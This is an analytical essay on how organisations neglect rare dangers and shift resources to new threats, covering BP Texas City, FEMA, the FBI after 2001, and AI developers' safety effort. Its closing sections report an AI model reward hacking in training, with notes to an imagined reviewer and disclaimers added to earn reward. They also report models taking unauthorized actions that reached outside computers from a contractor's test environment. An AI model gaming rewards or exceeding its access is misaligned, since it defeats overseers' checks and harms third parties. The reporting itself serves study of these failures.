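A disaster focuses an organisation's attention on safety only temporarily. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that drug companies turned their attention to safety after a serious error. As time passed without another, they shifted back to goals such as innovation and forgot what they had learned, which made a further serious error more likely. Safety effort therefore tends to be highest just after an accident and lowest after a long quiet period, whatever the underlying danger.

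NASA's record fits this pattern. After losing *Challenger*, it grounded the shuttle for 32 months and created a new safety office, but did not give the office the direct authority that the commission had recommended. Budget cuts and outsourcing later undid many of the changes, and the board found cases of one person filling more than one safety post. An organisation can also focus too narrowly while a failure still has its full attention. According to a status report published by SpaceRef, reviewers of NASA's recovery from *Columbia* thought its leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before flying again and had missed chances to address the deeper habits behind them.

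### What BP measured at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that the same vent system had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade. Operators had also run the tower too full during most of its recent start-ups, and managers hadn't investigated these events as near misses.

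Safety had nevertheless seemed to be improving, because BP judged it mainly by how often workers got hurt. Most such injuries come from falls, tools and vehicles. *Process safety*, the prevention of explosions, fires and toxic leaks, depends instead on things like sound pipes and working alarms. The Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker examined all five of BP's American refineries and similarly concluded, in the *Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007), that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

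Injury rates appealed to managers for the same reason that exploitation appeals to organisations in March's account, which is that feedback comes quickly. The rates change every month, so managers can see whether a campaign about handrails has worked. A refinery may go decades without a major explosion, so its count of explosions stays at zero while the pipes corrode. Measurement was only part of the problem. BP had ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% after its merger with Amoco, and internal audits had warned of serious problems at Texas City. Managers had information about the danger, but not as a number used to judge anyone's performance.

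Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding measured work can make things worse. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can pay only for what it can measure. Suppose an extra hour on a measured task is worth B₁ to the employer, an hour on an unmeasured task is worth B₂, and each extra measured hour displaces k hours of unmeasured work. If we ignore the cost of making pay depend on luck, the best bonus per measured hour is B₁ − kB₂. With B₁ = 3, B₂ = 5 and k = 0.6, the best bonus is zero. If B₂ were any higher, the employer would do better to discourage the measured work.

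The case for a weak bonus holds only if the two tasks compete for the same person's effort and people do some of the unmeasured work willingly without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a strong reward for one doesn't reduce effort on the other. The Baker panel recommended better measures of process safety, including early signs of trouble. Overdue inspections are one such sign that managers can count, although a crew under pressure can clear a backlog by inspecting badly.

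Pressure to meet a financial target can harm even the kind of safety that is easy to measure. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injury rates at American companies that just met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts were roughly 5 to 15% higher than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies that just met or barely beat forecasts also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. This fits the survey by Graham and colleagues, in which most financial executives said they would cut such spending to reach a target. Caskey and Ozel can't rule out every other difference between the companies, but the pattern isn't what we would expect if poor companies were simply more dangerous, because those that missed their forecasts had lower injury rates.

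### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations do dangerous work for decades with very few disasters. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. One early definition covered organisations that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Their existence suggests that feedback doesn't inevitably lead people to ignore rare disasters.

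Later researchers credited their success to a few habits. Staff treat small anomalies as symptoms of a problem in the whole system and distrust simple explanations. They watch daily operations closely and practise recovering from errors. In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. In a well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew had found the tool, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day. His commendation is an exception to what an engineer at a car company told Repenning and Sterman, that nobody ever gets credit for preventing an accident.

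This is real evidence against fatalism, but several features of these organisations make learning easier. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft repeatedly, so it gets rapid feedback about the small errors that can lead to large ones. NASA, by contrast, flew only 113 shuttle missions in 22 years. Iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and fixing problems as they appear, also gives developers plenty of experience, but mostly with failures that current users encounter. Reliable habits help most when a disaster has frequent, recognisable warning signs, and a danger that appears only in a more capable system may have none.

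The political scientist Scott Sagan also questioned whether organisations with good records were as safe as they looked. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation and seemed a strong case for high reliability. He found a series of serious close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis. His findings supported Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*, that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave no time to intervene. Researchers, like managers, can mistake a lucky organisation for a reliable one, especially if they choose organisations to study because of their clean records.

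### Hindsight and selection

Accident studies have the reverse problem, because they start from organisations that failed. Investigators nearly always find schedule pressure, budget cuts and ignored warnings, but they might find them just as easily at a refinery that never exploded. If 80% of organisations that had disasters were under schedule pressure, and so were 70% of those that didn't, schedule pressure would be a poor predictor of disaster. People who know the outcome also tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged this when it discussed the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches with Russian roulette. Unlike someone playing Russian roulette, who knows that death may be imminent, NASA's managers sincerely believed each launch was safe.

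Some criticism came before the accidents. In 1985 an advisory panel told NASA to stop treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle, and an independent team repeated the point in 1999. The reviewers in the SpaceRef report wrote before the shuttle flew again, though they admitted they had the benefit of hindsight about earlier decisions. Early warnings are still imperfect evidence, because large organisations receive many of them and no one counts those that came to nothing.

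Evidence that doesn't start from disasters is more convincing. Dillon and Tinsley changed only the outcome of the story, so differences between their participants' ratings can't result from selecting failures. Caskey and Ozel grouped companies by how their profits compared with forecasts, and the Du Pont figures compared plants that joined the programme with plants that did not. These studies support each step of the explanation separately: people take comfort from lucky escapes, financial targets can harm safety, and the benefits of protected maintenance arrive late. None of them shows how much the steps combined raise the chance of a rare catastrophe, and the accident reports can't show that either.

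Feynman also proposed a standard that doesn't require knowing the outcome. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong, however many flights had landed safely. Anyone could have applied this standard in 1985. It will sometimes raise false alarms, because designers can be too cautious and some deviations are harmless. An organisation may reasonably relax a design requirement once tests have shown that the deviation is safe, but before *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA had never tested what the foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

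## When resources move to the latest threat

After an attack or a scandal, an organisation usually moves people and money from its work on older dangers to the new one. *Crowding out* occurs when more effort on one danger reduces effort on another because both draw on the same limited resource. People often claim it has happened, but this is hard to prove because effort on one danger can fall for unrelated reasons while effort on another rises.

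A convincing case needs four things:

- a resource that both kinds of work use and that managers can't quickly increase
- a rise in what one danger receives
- a fall in what the other receives, compared with what it would otherwise have had
- no third cause that explains the fall.

A programme can lose funding to the latest threat even while its budget grows, because accounts rarely show what it would otherwise have received. If spending on longer-term risks rises from £10 million to £12 million but would have reached £20 million without the latest scare, the scare has cost the programme £8 million. A programme that was already shrinking may also appear to have lost money to the scare when it hasn't.

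### Media coverage, money and talent in AI safety

Krakovna asked in 2018 whether work on present and longer-term AI safety competed for media attention, funding or talent. The answer depends on the resource, and for some of them it has changed since.

She conceded some competition only for media attention. She thought coverage of superintelligence had been so alarmist that it hurt the field, and said she would be happy if the media dropped the subject and wrote about today's systems. On that view, longer-term safety would lose nothing if the coverage stopped. That was easier to say in 2018, when few politicians were reading about extinction. Total coverage of AI can also grow, so an article about extinction need not replace one about bias. An editor with one front page has to choose between them, but over a year the competition is probably weak.

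Krakovna found little competition for funding between work on present risks and work on longer-term ones. She added that the Future of Life Institute, which worries about advanced AI, had used part of its first grant programme for current problems. But a government institute, like a company, has one budget for both.

Krakovna found little competition for talent either, but some skills are useful for both kinds of work. An engineer who can secure a computer network or examine how a model works internally could spend this month on either kind of danger, and a company that moves her from one to the other is directly trading one against the other. Krakovna thought such work could also help with both, which would reduce the competition.

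So competition is most likely inside a single organisation, over people whose skills fit either job. Two American agencies that were extensively reorganised after the attacks of September 11, 2001 provide a better test than the AI field, because investigators later examined where the agencies' people and money went.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates disaster relief in the United States. In March 2003 it lost its independence and joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created in response to the September 11 attacks. On August 29, 2005, Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast. New Orleans flooded, well over a thousand people died, and help was slow to arrive. Terrorism had been the department's present threat, while a hurricane flooding New Orleans was a longer-term risk, very likely over a century but unlikely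 in any one year.

The department's planning focused mainly on terrorism. A month before the storm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 12 of the department's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks and only one was a major hurricane. In April 2005 the department ran a large national exercise that simulated chemical and biological attacks.

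Inquiries by the House and the Senate in 2006 found that FEMA had been short of money, staff and practice before Hurricane Katrina. In June 2004 its senior field officers warned its director, Michael Brown, that the national response teams were unprepared and had no funds for training, exercises or equipment. By the time Katrina arrived, FEMA's vacancy rate had been above 15% for over a year. In July 2004 the agency held an exercise called Hurricane Pam, which simulated a very similar disaster, but a shortage of money delayed the follow-up planning, which was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

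This looks like crowding out, and Brown told Congress that the department had drained his agency of money and people. But it is hard to tell how far FEMA's budget fell, because the merger moved programmes in and out of the agency, so totals before and after 2003 don't cover the same work. The merger itself is also a third cause. Combining 22 agencies disrupts budgets and drives away experienced staff whatever the new department's mission is, so FEMA might have suffered just as much in a department devoted to floods.

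Other causes of the disaster had little to do with FEMA's resources. Floodwalls designed by the Army Corps of Engineers gave way, and the mayor ordered everyone to leave New Orleans only the day before landfall. Brown avoided his superiors during the crisis because he thought calling them would waste time. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent and terrorism wasn't its priority.

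The Coast Guard joined the same department in the same month as FEMA, took on a great deal of counterterrorism work, and still rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. Joining a department centred on terrorism therefore didn't by itself ruin an agency's work on natural disasters. But the Coast Guard's budget had grown, and the law that created the department forbade significant cuts to its older missions. Its crews also practised rescue every week, while FEMA's response to a catastrophe depended on plans and exercises that it could put off.

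GAO also found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted emergency services to have would be useful in natural disasters and accidents as well as attacks. Much of the terrorism money could therefore have prepared people for a hurricane too. There is good evidence that FEMA's preparation suffered, but only moderate evidence that counterterrorism caused this, rather than the merger or older weaknesses.

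### What the FBI planned and what it did

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) kept much better records, because its agents log the time they spend on each kind of case. In May 2002 its director made counterterrorism the top priority and formally transferred more than 500 agents from criminal work. *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, compares the financial years 2000 and 2004. "Bank fraud" in the table means fraud against any financial institution.

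| Measure | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working on traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
| Criminal cases opened | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |
| Agents working on white-collar crime | 2,385 | 1,882 | −21% |
| Agents working on bank fraud | 499 | 337 | −32% |
| Agents on bank fraud under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |
| Bank fraud matters sent to federal prosecutors | 3,243 | 1,543 | −52% |

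By 2004 the FBI had formally moved 1,143 posts out of criminal work, but the number of agents actually doing that work had fallen by 2,190, nearly twice the planned cut. Headquarters had told field offices to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed, so supervisors took agents off criminal cases as new leads came in. In white-collar crime, the formal cut was 118 posts but the actual fall was about 500 agents, so the staffing plan showed only about a quarter of the loss.

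The order to leave nothing unaddressed also set no limit on how many agents to move. In the earlier example of 100 safety staff, an emergency justifies moving people only until the next person would do as much good by staying. The FBI's field offices had to address even the weakest terrorism leads before working on any fraud case, however serious. Some of those leads were presumably worth less than the fraud cases agents dropped to follow them, but supervisors had no authority to make that comparison.

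Officials in some federal prosecutors' offices told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that the FBI had moved experienced fraud investigators to counterterrorism, and that the quality of its financial cases had suffered. Other federal agencies did not make up for the FBI's reduced work on bank fraud. Between 2000 and 2004, the number of bank fraud matters that prosecutors received from all federal agencies fell by 1,701, and the FBI accounted for 1,700 of that drop.

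This comes close to meeting all four conditions. Agents are a shared resource that takes years to expand, terrorism work grew, criminal work shrank, and officials said the growth in terrorism work was the reason. Other causes explain part of the fall in criminal work, though. In March 2001, six months before the attacks, the FBI had adopted a policy of doing less about bank robberies, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General noted. The drug programme lost the most posts, about 550 according to GAO's *FBI Transformation* (2004), and another federal agency could do much of that work. The FBI may have wanted to leave some of these areas anyway, and the attacks gave it a good reason to do so.

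Reduced enforcement effort also doesn't necessarily lead to more crime, and in 2004 GAO's auditors called the data on that question inconclusive. When the Inspector General surveyed state and local police, 61% of respondents reported no effect on their white-collar investigations, 9% reported harm and 11% reported a benefit. Interviewees were more negative, particularly about bank fraud, which local forces often lacked the expertise to pursue.

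*The Effectiveness of White‐Collar Crime Enforcement* (Nguyen, 2021) provides the best evidence on crime itself. Nguyen compared FBI field offices that shifted heavily to counterterrorism with those that shifted less, using differences in the size of local Muslim populations, which had no obvious connection to local fraud. Offices that shifted more referred fewer white-collar cases to prosecutors, and wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions then increased more in their areas. A national change, such as a new law, would have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference. The comparison could still mislead if areas with larger Muslim populations, many of them big cities, would have seen larger increases in financial crime anyway.

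### Did the shift weaken the response to mortgage fraud?

A bigger claim is that moving agents to counterterrorism helped cause the financial crisis of 2008. In September 2004 Chris Swecker, the FBI's head of criminal investigations, warned that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic, and said he thought the bureau could prevent a crisis as damaging as the savings-and-loan failures of the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI saw threat of loan crisis*, Swecker and his colleagues asked for more help but got less. About 100 agents were working on mortgage fraud in 2007, compared with about 1,000 on bank fraud during the savings-and-loan crisis.

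The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress created to explain the crash, asked the Justice Department whether diverting 500 white-collar investigators had hindered its work on mortgage fraud. The department replied that fewer agents worked on white-collar crime than in 2001, but that the combined number on bank fraud and securities fraud had risen. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the question, because the reply compared 2001 with 2010, and by then the FBI had tripled its mortgage fraud agents since 2007. Prevention would have had to happen between about 2003 and 2006, and the Inspector General's figures show that bank fraud work was well down in 2004.

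Attorney General Eric Holder was more candid in person, saying that the diversion may have made it harder to pursue the risky banking practices behind the crisis (Claims Journal, *Commission Presses U.S. AG Holder on FBI’s Mortgage Fraud Focus*, 2010). The exact effect is unknown because the FBI had no separate category for mortgage fraud cases until 2007. For three years after its own warning, it couldn't track how many people it had assigned to mortgage fraud.

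The FBI saved resources by concentrating on large cases, which probably made things worse. The department's reply describes a focus on mortgage frauds with losses above $1 million, then the value of two or three home loans. This focus is sensible if each case stands alone, but an epidemic of mortgage fraud consists largely of small cases, and an agency that drops them loses track of how fast they are multiplying.

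Even so, the weak response has strong rival explanations. Regulators with direct power over the banks boasted of leaving them alone. Lenders were making money and had little reason to report fraud. Rising house prices hid the losses, since a borrower who couldn't pay could sell at a profit. The administration also had other priorities, including illegal immigration and child pornography. Corporate fraud, by contrast, received more agents in 2004 than in 2000, after the collapse of the energy company Enron made it a public scandal. The smaller pool of fraud investigators therefore shifted its effort towards the kind of fraud that had already done visible damage.

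Later events suggest that low priority mattered as well as a lack of staff. PBS's *Watchdog Calls Out DOJ for Mortgage Fraud Response* describes an Inspector General's finding that between 2009 and 2011 the FBI ranked mortgage fraud as the lowest threat in its lowest category of crime. The FBI received $196 million to investigate such fraud over that period, yet by 2011 fewer agents were working on it, which the shortage of agents after 2001 can't explain.

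Even with more agents, the FBI probably would not have prevented the crash. Its largest mortgage fraud operation in 2008 led to charges against 406 people over losses of about $1 billion, while banks had written off more than $300 billion in bad investments within a year. Early prosecutions might have deterred other fraudsters, but much of the reckless lending was legal, and a former prosecutor told the Los Angeles Times that it was far from clear how much of the damage came from fraud. The shift to counterterrorism very probably let some mortgage fraud go unpunished, but it was at most a small cause of the financial crisis.

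It was reasonable to move many agents to counterterrorism after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people. The mistakes were letting the transfer grow to almost twice its planned size and failing to react when the bureau's own experts reported a new danger. Governments still make similar moves. Bantz (2026), in *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms*, reports that tax fraud investigations and money-laundering fines fell sharply in 2025 as President Trump shifted federal agents from financial crime to immigration.

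### The finite pool of worry

The *finite pool of worry* is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that when they become more worried about one danger, they worry less about others. Such a limit is less obvious than the fact that an agent can work on only one case at a time. The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested it in 1991, and Elke Weber later used it to explain why concern about climate change fades when the economy is bad. Early support came from Argentine farmers, whose worry about politics fell as their worry about the climate rose, although the political risk had not changed.

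The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry within weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain about climate change in April 2019 and June 2020. Their concern about the climate hardly changed, though it should have dropped sharply if worry were finite.

Matthew Sisco, Weber and other colleagues then separated worry from attention. They found that people who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change, the opposite of what a finite pool predicts. But people gave less attention to the climate, for example by posting about it less on social media. The finding about attention matters more for an organisation, because prevention depends on what its leaders spend their time on. Executives may sincerely say in a survey that a longer-term risk worries them as much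 as ever, even if they have not discussed it for six months.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The same question has divided people who work on AI. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This is the distraction argument mentioned earlier.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in total. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome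 was and how much it would matter.

Headlines about catastrophe led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing one. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased participants' estimates of AI's capacity to cause those harms too. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

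One result in the second experiment went the other way, with people who had read about catastrophe rating the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). There was no such fall in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, so chance is a reasonable explanation. But the third experiment included only Americans, while half the participants in the second were British, so it doesn't rule out a small effect in Britain.

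The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants read only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news, and the experiments measured their opinions soon afterwards. The experiments are good evidence against an immediate effect on the public, but weaker evidence about what happens to funding, which critics now focus on.

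In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of algorithms, published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take longer-term risks seriously but object to one way of calculating them, in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost endless number of future people, outweighs any harm to people alive today. They argue that this method also favours dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes. In their view, a slower route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until societies can no longer act together, receives less attention although it may be about as plausible. They acknowledge that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

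Loi and colleagues point to where money and influence have gone. The foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and OpenAI had begun offering grants for work on superhuman systems. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They also think extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, since preparing for it costs them less than answering for harm they are doing now.

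Most of this evidence shows that resources for longer-term risks rose. Crowding out also requires that resources for present harms fell as a result, and they don't show that present harms would otherwise have received Open Philanthropy's money. The senator's office is a better example, because a legislator has few staff and a full calendar, but we would need to know what he would otherwise have worked on. Their objection to the calculation also doesn't apply to people who prepare for a disaster a few years away without counting future people.

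Loi and colleagues are still right to look at budgets rather than opinions. A survey participant can rate both bias and extinction at 8 out of 10, because the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, but a research council dividing £10 million between them can give more to one only by giving less to the other. The people who divide the money are also different from those who answer surveys, and a few dozen donors, ministers and executives could change their priorities without moving public opinion. So the public could remain as worried about bias as ever while every new grant went to work on extinction risk, and Hoes and Gilardi's results would be the same.

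Resources can also move towards present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If politicians follow public concern, democratic pressure will pull effort in that direction, even while some wealthy donors pull it towards longer-term risks.

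### From safety to security in Britain

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which seems at first to confirm AlgorithmWatch's fear. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the institute's decision to drop bias from its work as backpedalling on its 2023 pledge. The institute also gained closer ties to defence and intelligence bodies and a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Its existing work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyber-attacks moved to the centre of its public mission.

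Five months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping future AI systems under control. Loi and colleagues cite the project's stated premise that today's methods will probably be insufficient for those systems. So within half a year the institute had stopped working on bias, a present harm, and expanded its work on a longer-term risk. But it had also taken on more work against fraud and child sexual abuse, which are as immediate as bias. Its focus had shifted towards crime and national security, which include both present and longer-term dangers.

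Politics explains the change at least as well as scarcity does. Kraus describes a wider retreat from AI safety among democracies and attributes it to the Trump administration, competition with China, lobbying by companies and growing evidence that AI makes money. In Washington, senior Republicans were treating "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy, and the American institute soon dropped "safety" from its name as well. A British government that wanted good relations with them had a motive to drop bias from its institute's work even if the institute had staff to spare. The retreat began before Trump's election. France turned against strict rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, when it had a promising AI company of its own to protect.

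To show that work on alignment or security displaced work on bias, one would need to know how many of the institute's staff were working on bias before February 2025 and what they did next. If only a few were, the minister dropped a promise to work on bias rather than an established programme.

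## How AI developers have divided their safety effort

Investigators could see how the FBI divided its effort because agents logged their hours. Outsiders have to infer an AI company's choices from company posts, leaks and letters. These sources cover computing power, staff and time. Most concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to explain themselves after a disputed promise at OpenAI and a series of security incidents at both companies.

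### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, a clear case of longer-term work. The company gave the project four years and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

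Ten months later both had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised share. The team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

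It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. According to the same source, nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. On the last reading, 1 to 2% in the first year was on schedule. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, so OpenAI owed 20. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, it would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the 20 it owed would be about 1.3% of the total. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so work outside Superalignment could count.

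All this makes the promise weaker than it sounded. But the company had little reason to close the team in the first year if it meant to deliver most of the chips in the fourth.

The episode resembles the kind of reversal expected under present bias, although committing resources in advance is supposed to prevent it. OpenAI had committed computing power four years ahead but never made it a fixed line in the quarterly budget, so the team had to make the case for it again every three months.

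Kahn's sources also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. In November 2023 he voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, while another said it had been there from the start. If the five are right, part of the shortage came from an internal power struggle rather than from how people weigh present and distant dangers.

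Leike blamed commercial priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If he is right, the company put products ahead of safety, rather than present safety work ahead of longer-term safety work. The refused chips may have gone to products, to training the next model or to safety work on current ones, and each would support a different explanation.

The reply from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is better evidence of a shift between present and longer-term work. As Kahn describes it, they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories for controlling later ones, and they called for "a very tight feedback loop". March's account of exploitation predicts this preference, because testing a current model gives results within days. The preference is also reasonable, since Ord put a low value on early research into a specific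 risk, and a team theorising about superintelligence in 2023 could easily have worked on the wrong problem.

According to Goldman (2024), OpenAI folded the team into its broader research. The company presented this as better than keeping safety researchers isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, takes that argument seriously but grants that critics had good reason for doubt. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building models can influence those models sooner, but nobody can then measure how much longer-term work is being done. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by late August 2024.

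### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangers, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

Competition is the most likely explanation, since a developer earns nothing from a finished model during testing while rivals release theirs. In the race model, shorter testing corresponds to a team lowering its safety level to raise its score. But the race model assumes that less testing time means less safety, which OpenAI denies in its reply. Developers could settle this by running the short automated tests and a long human examination on the same AI model, then counting the dangers found only in the long examination.

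Most of the threatened tests were for models that would reach the public within weeks, so OpenAI was trading present safety against an earlier launch. We can therefore learn little about longer-term risks from the episode.

### Anthropic's spring of 2026

Anthropic began two large safety efforts in April 2026, one on its training tasks and the other on its defences against intruders. It described both in an August 31 post that also covered its summer incidents.

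The first concerned *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earned a high score. Each task and its scoring make up an environment, and a badly built environment rewards cheating, which is known as reward hacking. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

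By spring, Anthropic's staff were building environments faster than the company could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and new faults appeared faster than people could fix them. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. This happened because of misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time.

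Anthropic then froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software so that every environment had to meet a common specification, while the environments' builders tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work, and let them back only after repair.

This fits the capability trap closely. Production had outpaced maintenance, and the neglected maintenance was making production worse. Managers under pressure usually resist remedies like the freeze, but Anthropic carried it out while competing with OpenAI, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent them.

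The repair was incomplete. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Reviewers may have come to accept such faults after seeing many flagged environments do no visible harm, which would be normalization of deviance. They may also have been tired and had too many warnings to check. Anthropic has not said why reviewers dismissed the warnings, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

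The second effort was a company-wide drive to harden Anthropic's defences, which the security team directed in early April. It took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company gives three reasons: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, Anthropic's own staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older controls couldn't handle, and new computer systems were appearing faster than a security team of fixed size could protect them.

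Around 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers stopped working on reinforcement learning or pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return, and most teams had done so by early summer. Meanwhile, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and customer data, blocked outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made its internal services verify each other's identity.

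The engineers were transferred in April, as Fortune (2026) correctly reports, before the security incidents that came to light in the summer. ITPro wrongly placed the transfer after the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* gives the same impression by mentioning the transfer, without a date, among changes made after them.

Anthropic says that when it made the transfer in April, it was acting on a forecast about what its new model would attract, before any known attack had forced it to. A transfer in August would have been a reaction to a public embarrassment, like the FBI's after September 11. Urgency and threat rigidity therefore explain the April transfer poorly. However, this account comes only from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing foresight when it wrote it.

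### What the security drive missed

The drive overlooked test environments, especially those run by other companies. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in a third party's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's staff had watched some high-risk tests live, but they usually had automated tools check a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

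Representative Casar, citing Anthropic's reply to him, says the earliest incident took place in April. Anthropic was overhauling its security that month, so the overhaul coincided with the first time one of its models got into a stranger's computers, but didn't reveal the intrusion. Casar argues that nothing in the reply suggests Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own. He also complained that the company hadn't answered his question about whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing firm Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23. Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the July incidents, which is true in the narrow sense that the models didn't have to break out of Anthropic's systems.

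The drive concentrated on Anthropic's own buildings and machines, but the failure was at a contractor, a good example of what Levinthal and March described as organisations overlooking parts of a system outside their own view. The same weakness later appeared in a different form. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that Cathedral Systems, a security start-up taking part in a programme that invites researchers to look for flaws, got into some of Anthropic's commercial, personnel and IT systems through other companies' software. Anthropic said that users' conversations, its source code and its model weights were safe.

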